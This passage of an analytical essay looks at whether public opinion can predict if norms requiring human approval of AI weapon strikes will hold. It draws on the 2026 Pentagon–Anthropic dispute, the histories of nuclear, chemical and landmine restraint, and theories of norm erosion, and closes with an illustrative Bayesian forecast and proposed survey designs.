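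The largest dispute so far began in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its contract's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. This objection concerns outcomes, and better engineering could remove it. The Pentagon replied that it had no wish to use the models that way but that a supplier could not dictate military policy.

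On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for foreign threats. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington left a separate designation in place.

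Since the Pentagon denied wanting to use Claude in autonomous weapons, the episode can't show that Anthropic prevented any such use. It does show what a supplier can lose by refusing a customer and how quickly the customer can replace it. The Pentagon had signed contracts with four leading AI companies in 2025. If each had a 70% chance of refusing some use, and they decided independently, the chance that all four would refuse is 0.7⁴, or 24%. But their decisions aren't independent, because companies watch one another, and employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. A first refusal can strengthen restraint by encouraging others to refuse, or weaken it by giving a rival the chance to win the contract.

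Public reaction had some effect. Customers moved to Anthropic's app, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Within days OpenAI strengthened the contract's language, but mainly on the surveillance of Americans, which people may have cared about more than how their army would kill foreigners.

### What publics knew and could do about it

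Majorities in the Ipsos polls oppose autonomous weapons, while some governments develop them and resist a ban. Most documented uses do not conflict with the polls, because the software that armies are known to use widely recommends targets for a person to approve, and surveys have found much less objection to it. Evidence of weapons choosing which people to attack is so thin that there is no clear case of a public knowing about such use, opposing it and being ignored.

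The polls predict what governments say in Geneva less well. Of the nine publics that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed, the British were the least accepting of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Yet their government resisted binding rules, while Italy, whose public was more accepting, joined the October call for negotiations. Israel fits better, since its public was among the most supportive in the Ipsos poll and its government voted against the UN resolution. A close match was never likely, because the survey asked about a weapon and the governments were voting on negotiations.

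Public knowledge of autonomous targeting differs a great deal between countries. Israelis could read about Lavender in Hebrew within months of its use, in the middle of a war that most of them supported. Ukrainians know that their army relies on drones, because many of them donate money to buy them, but donors would not see the point at which a drone stops being under human control. In the United States, the Anthropic dispute put the subject in the headlines. Varella, in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, notes that the dispute brought autonomous weapons to public attention just as the experts met in Geneva in March.

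Even a public that knows and cares needs some way to object, and Russians have less recourse than Americans. The American rules are in a Pentagon directive, which the president can order changed without a vote in Congress. Gallego could write a letter asking for information.

In Germany, objectors could stop the government because parliament has to approve large arms purchases. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then part of the governing coalition, refused to support arming the country's remotely piloted drones, saying the public debate had been too short. A later coalition, led by the Social Democrats, accepted armed drones to protect soldiers abroad, and parliament's committees approved the weapons in April 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The objection delayed the purchase by about sixteen months, but it was milder than it would be to an autonomous weapon because these drones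 have human pilots.

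## What the findings allow a forecast to say

Nobody knows how the dispute over autonomous targeting will end, so a forecast has to be based on the records of nuclear weapons, gas and landmines. The table compares these three cases on the four tests: whether more approval goes with more use (level), whether armies use the most disliked weapons least (rank), whether the conditions that change survey answers also change decisions (sensitivity), and whether survey answers predict how long a norm lasts (durability).

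| Test | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Landmines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | No link: the US did not use the bomb in Korea at 28% support or at 40% | Consistent: most Americans opposed gas, and the US did not use it | No comparable polls |
| Rank | Matches: most disliked, and used in one war | Roughly matches, but in 1945 the US dropped atomic bombs and kept its gas in storage | No ranking includes mines |
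| Sensitivity | Mixed: leaders cared about targets and effectiveness, but troop deaths did not lead them to use the bomb after 1945 | Partial: casualties moved the public and the generals, but nobody asked Truman | Fits, without polls: exits followed proof that mines worked and a growing threat |
| Durability | Depends on the question: 85% approved of the 1945 bombings, but nearly 70% wanted no further use | Misleading: opposition fell 21 points in nine months, but the norm survived the war | Misleading, without polls: 26 years with no exits, then five |

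The landmine column uses no survey data. A real forecast needs surveys taken while leaders can still choose whether to use the weapon. Polls about gas in 1944 and 1945, and about the bomb during the Korean War, met that condition. But the ranking comes from a 2023 experiment, conducted after nearly all the wars it should match. Its respondents had lived almost entirely in a world where no army used nuclear weapons, and the abhorrence they reported may be a result of that long non-use.

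The match could also easily have happened by chance. Conventional, chemical and nuclear weapons can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking would match the record one time in six.

All three records also come from norms that succeeded well enough to become famous. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) lists attempts to limit weapons from the crossbow onwards, including failed rules for submarines and failed limits on bombing cities. Modern polling began only in the 1930s, so nobody can check how strongly the public of 1914 objected to sinking merchant ships without warning. If people objected as strongly as Americans now object to nuclear weapons, then strong disapproval has been followed by the collapse of a norm as well as by restraint.

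### Other reasons for the ranking

A forecaster with no surveys could have produced the same order by counting the countries that own each type of weapon. Every army has conventional weapons, far fewer have had chemical ones, and nine countries have nuclear ones. On this evidence, the surveys don't improve on this count, as they would need to do to be useful.

Ranking the weapons by battlefield usefulness also gives the same order. Commanders can fire shells almost anywhere, gas needs the right weather, and a nuclear weapon usually does far more damage than a commander wants. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that states weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, and that arms control works best on weapons that aren't especially valuable. Their main example complicates the survey findings. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering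 than chemical ones, but governments have largely given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective politically.

Americans dislike nuclear weapons slightly more than chemical ones, but their government has destroyed its declared chemical weapons and kept its nuclear arsenal. The survey ranking therefore fits which weapons armies use but contradicts which weapons states own. Going from owning a weapon to using it is a large step for most weapons but a small one for autonomous targeting, because an army that owns the capability may be able to turn it on with a software setting.

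Fear of retaliation could also produce the ranking. Scharre and Lamberth cite James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Democracies were a partial exception, because their domestic institutions can keep them complying for a while after an enemy has stopped. If public opinion restrains armies anywhere, it is probably in democracies. But Scharre and Lamberth also quote Rebecca Crootof's finding, from her analysis of the history of weapons bans, that the influence of advocacy groups and public opinion is "far from decisive". Crootof and Sean Watts, whose criteria they review, both put a weapon's effectiveness first.

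These explanations are easier to separate when an army had several of the weapons and its enemy could hardly reply in kind. The United States was roughly in that position in Vietnam and, after Germany's surrender, against Japan. In Vietnam it used conventional bombs and tear gas but no nuclear weapons, in line with the ranking. Against Japan it used nuclear weapons but not gas, contrary to the ranking. With one case that fits and one that doesn't, the ranking is a fair guide to which weapons will cause a government political trouble, but poor evidence that disapproval is what restrains armies.

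### Autonomous targeting beside the older weapons

| Feature | Nuclear | Chemical | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible threshold | Any nuclear explosion | Clear for nerve or mustard gas, blurred for tear gas | Clear: the victim sets off the mine | A software setting, or a few seconds of an officer's attention |
| Stigma | Strongest in the American ranking | Nearly as strong | Unranked; campaigners built it in the 1990s | Majority opposition, which shrinks if the weapon is safer |
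| Usefulness | Great as a threat, small on the battlefield | Modest | High for a defender expecting invasion | High where jamming cuts radio links |
| Effect of a rival's use | Probably retaliation | Often use in return | Neighbours left the ban | Public support for adoption rises |
| Verification | Inspections | Inspections | Stockpile declarations only | No agreed method |
| Legal status | Five states may lawfully own them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ban that nearly all states have joined | Ban without the largest armies | No specific treaty |

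On most of these features, autonomous targeting looks more like landmines than nuclear weapons, and the landmine ban has recently lost members. Autonomous targeting is also much harder to observe than mines.

Submarine warfare is an older case and may be a closer one. The law of the sea once required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking it. Lamberth and Scharre note that Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships, and the restraint did not last. Requiring a person to approve each strike by an AI weapon likewise makes the weapon less useful, because approval needs a radio link that the enemy can jam.

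Armies could also break such a rule by accident. Germany and Britain entered the Second World War trying to spare each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler answered with the Blitz. If a drone lost its link and attacked the wrong people, the attack could look deliberate, and the army that launched it would struggle to prove otherwise.

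A rule's wording can also weaken it. Before the First World War, governments had banned gas only when projectiles released it, so Germany's chlorine attack at Ypres, which used canisters, was technically allowed. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held better in war than rules that permit some uses. The principles that experts adopted in Geneva in September 2026 leave out attacks in which a person decides on the specific target and the timing. An army could stretch "decides" to cover an officer who approves a long list of targets at once.

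Verification is probably the biggest difference between military AI and nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones for other weapons since the Second World War. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares military AI with biological weapons, whose ban is notoriously hard to verify, and predicts that AI will be harder still, because software is intangible, changes quickly and is hard to sort into civilian and military kinds. Lamberth and Scharre are more hopeful, and suggest intrusive inspections, limits on computing hardware, or rules about things visible from outside, such as a weapon's size and payload. Rules on size or hardware could limit the damage an autonomous drone does, but inspectors can't use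 them to tell whether a person approved a strike.

The lack of a treaty matters less than it might seem. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status has had little effect on whether restraint lasts, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without a formal agreement. Stigma also doesn't have to depend on the death toll. Goddard and Larkin recount that supporters of gas argued after the First World War that it killed fewer people than high explosives, but its association with poison still made it seem illegitimate. People could come to loathe autonomous weapons in the same way, even if the weapons prove accurate.

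Timing may matter more than either. States have successfully banned some weapons in advance, such as blinding lasers, and Lamberth and Scharre think this is easier while armies don't yet depend on the weapon. Pope Leo XIV and many campaign groups want rules before AI weapons become too common to regulate easily, ABC News reports. The time for early rules has passed in Ukraine for software that guides a drone to a target its pilot has chosen, but it probably hasn't passed for weapons that choose which people to attack.

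### What erosion would look like

Scholars disagree about when a norm has failed, so a forecast has to define failure before it can estimate how likely it is. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2013) treats a norm as eroding when violations become widespread and others no longer describe them as violations. Disputes about how to apply a norm are normal and can clarify it. One of the paper's examples is the responsibility to protect, the principle that governments must shield their people from atrocities and that other states should step in if they don't. When a French minister invoked it after a cyclone in Myanmar, other governments rejected this use, which made clear that the principle did not cover natural disasters.

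By contrast, the norm against commercial whaling weakened after states had complied with it. The International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium in 1982, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union formally objected. By the end of the decade even the objectors had stopped commercial whaling, partly because the United States threatened trade sanctions. The argument then moved from how to apply the ban to whether it was justified at all.

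Both kinds of dispute are already under way over autonomous targeting. When journalists reported on Lavender, the Israeli military answered that analysts examine each target, and so accepted that somebody should. The United States has argued in Geneva that no ban is needed, disputing the proposed norm itself. More arguments of the second kind would be an early sign that the norm is eroding. So would silence from other governments after an army admitted to attacks that no person had approved.

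Percy and Sandholtz argue in *Why norms rarely die* (2022) that scholars declare norms dead too readily. They re-examine four norms said to have died (those against mercenaries, torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the rule that states must declare war before fighting) and find that other norms replaced them, their content changed, or they became obsolete. They also reject compliance as a measure of strength, since a norm can survive many violations. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann agree that violations don't necessarily weaken a norm but think constant non-compliance eventually destroys it.

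Percy and Sandholtz may well be right from the standpoint of a historian of ideas, but their argument is less comforting for anyone who cares about restraint. Suppose that by 2036 every army still promises "human control", but the phrase has come to mean that an officer switches on a system in the morning and reads its report at night. Machines would then be choosing whom to kill, yet on Percy and Sandholtz's account the norm would have survived in modified form.

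A precise rule is harder to weaken in this way, but it may be more likely to disappear altogether. Panke and Petersohn find that a precise norm disappears when its challengers are stronger than its defenders and its wider setting is changing, because it can't be reinterpreted to fit. They also find that vague norms in stable settings survive strong challenges. With the clarity that Lamberth and Scharre recommend, a ban on autonomous killing could therefore work better for some years and then end more abruptly. The American requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is very vague, and could last indefinitely while restraining very little.

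Researchers disagree about how much the challengers' power matters. Dal Mastio and Panizza summarise research by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann in which institutions and the form of the dispute mattered more than power. Zimmermann and colleagues found that power mattered in their historical cases, but that in contemporary cases challengers began attacking a norm's core claims because they thought international institutions were procedurally unfair. This is a risk for supporters of a treaty whether they stay in Geneva, where Russia and the United States have a veto, or leave, which would let both countries call the resulting treaty unfair.

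Governments can also turn their own publics against a new norm. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons 2022) tested this on 1,219 Americans. Official criticism of the treaty banning nuclear weapons raised opposition to it, especially criticism about security or the treaty's institutional flaws. The criticism had little effect on people's existing dislike of nuclear arms. If autonomous weapons are similar, a government could turn its voters against a treaty while polls still showed that most people disliked the weapons.

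### A worked forecast

The example below uses illustrative numbers to show how a forecaster could combine a survey with other evidence. The forecast is about whether a norm requiring human approval of strikes will hold for ten years. The norm holds if, at the end of 2036, attacks on people without human approval are still uncommon and most governments still condemn them.

Start at even odds, or 50%. That is an admission of ignorance more than an estimate, because the landmine record offered base rates of 3% and 83% for leaving, depending on which countries the forecaster counted. Then update for each piece of evidence with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds:

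new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the norm will hold ÷ chance of seeing it if the norm will fail)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose surveys find strong opposition to autonomous killing in 70% of cases where a norm against it later holds and in 50% of cases where the norm later fails. The ratio is 70 ÷ 50, or 1.4. If the odds that the norm holds were 1 to 1 before the survey, a finding of strong opposition raises them to 1.4 to 1, a probability of 1.4 ÷ 2.4, or about 58%.

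A rival might openly use weapons that choose their own human targets. If that happens in 24% of cases where the norm will hold and 80% of cases where it will fail, the likelihood ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.80, or 0.3. The odds that the norm will hold fall to 1.4 × 0.3, or 0.42 to 1, and the chance falls to 0.42 ÷ 1.42, about 30%.

If open use by a rival has a ratio of 0.3, its absence must raise the chance. By the same assumptions, ten years without open use would have a ratio of 76 ÷ 20, or 3.8, which would raise the chance from 58% to about 84%. A forecast made before anyone knows what the rival will do should stay at 58%, because that figure already accounts for possible open use.

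The result depends heavily on the ratios:

| Ratio for the rival's open use | Survey ratio 1 (no information) | Survey ratio 1.4 | Survey ratio 2 | Survey ratio 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 50% | 58% | 67% | 77% |
| 0.6 | 38% | 46% | 55% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 30% | 38% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 12% | 17% | 25% |

The starting probability matters just as much. With likelihood ratios of 1.4 and 0.3, a forecaster who began at 25% would end at 12%, and one who began at 75% would end at 56%.

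A survey would need a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 to cancel out a rival's open use. For example, it would have to find strong opposition in 90% of the cases where a norm will hold and only 27% of those where it will fail. The three records give no evidence that surveys can separate the cases so well. Before 2022, the usual signs of support for the landmine ban were much the same in Norway, which stayed in the treaty, and Finland, which left. Evidence that looks the same in both cases has a ratio of 1. A ratio of 1.4 is probably about the highest that past cases justify.

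The 0.3 is also debatable. Morrow's findings and the exits from the landmine treaty support a low number. But Roosevelt kept his pledge on gas after Japan had used it in China. A rival's violation does not always end restraint, so 0.1 looks too pessimistic.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the norm will hold, and they probably aren't. In the survey experiment on AI on the battlefield, news that rivals were developing autonomous weapons raised support for them, so a poll taken before a rival openly uses them is out of date afterwards. Opposition that persisted after the news would be better evidence. If it had a ratio of 2.5, the chance would be about 43% instead of 30%.

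Forecasters can make a similar mistake with repeated polls. If five surveys ask nearly the same question in the same calm conditions and each finds 60% opposition, the later ones add little to the first. Treating them as independent would multiply the odds by 1.4 five times, raising the chance from 50% to 84%. The right answer is much closer to 58%, the result of multiplying once.

### Studies that would predict better

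A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, would show changes in opinion more reliably than the Ipsos polls, which drew new samples each time. With two separate samples of 1,000 people, the margin of error on a change is about 4.4 points. If the same 1,000 people answer twice and their answers correlate at 0.7, it is about 2.4 points. A panel would also show whose opinions changed, which is necessary to test Horowitz and Maxey's theory of stable attitudes. However, people drop out of panels, and those who stay tend to care more about the subject.

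Researchers also need to study the situation in which norms break down, when keeping them means falling behind a rival. In surveys on autonomous weapons, they have varied accuracy, troop safety and what other countries are developing, but they have seldom asked how large a rival's lead people would tolerate. They could randomly assign people to read that requiring human approval means losing no more drones than the enemy, or 10%, 25% or 50% more, and find where support for the rule drops below half. Half of each group could read that the enemy keeps the same rule, and the other half that the enemy has abandoned it.

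Dal Mastio and Panizza describe research in which people follow a norm when they expect others to follow it and to approve of it, so the same survey should ask what respondents expect other people and other governments to do. Conditional questions can reveal views that a simple question for or against would hide. For example, most of the American soldiers surveyed in Hawaii in 1944 favoured using gas only in retaliation.

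Surveys could also usefully ask what people count as a violation. Respondents could read about an officer who approves 200 names in an hour, or a drone that picks its own target inside an area a commander has chosen, and say whether a person controlled the attack. If the share answering yes rose over the years, the norm's meaning would be changing even if support for "human control" stayed high.

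Elite samples matter more for military AI than for nuclear weapons, where the decision rests with a president. Many officers and programme managers will decide how much time an operator gets and what a drone does when its link fails. Researchers could put the same questions every year to staff colleges, defence ministries and parliaments in several countries, to help offset the small size of each sample. They should also ask respondents what they think the public and their colleagues want, since American foreign policy leaders guessed the public's views so badly.

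None of this would establish that surveys predict anything unless researchers commit to forecasts in advance. They could publish a probability beforehand and score it once the outcome is known. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The fair comparison is between forecasts that use the survey and forecasts that use the same information without it.

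If surveys let forecasters move from 50% to a well-founded 60%, their average Brier score would improve only from 0.25 to 0.24, and they would need around 400 events to distinguish that gain from luck. Wars and nuclear crises are too rare to provide that many. Researchers might reach that number by pooling votes on arms purchases, treaty signatures and withdrawals, revisions of military directives, and public reactions to particular strikes across many countries and several kinds of weapon.
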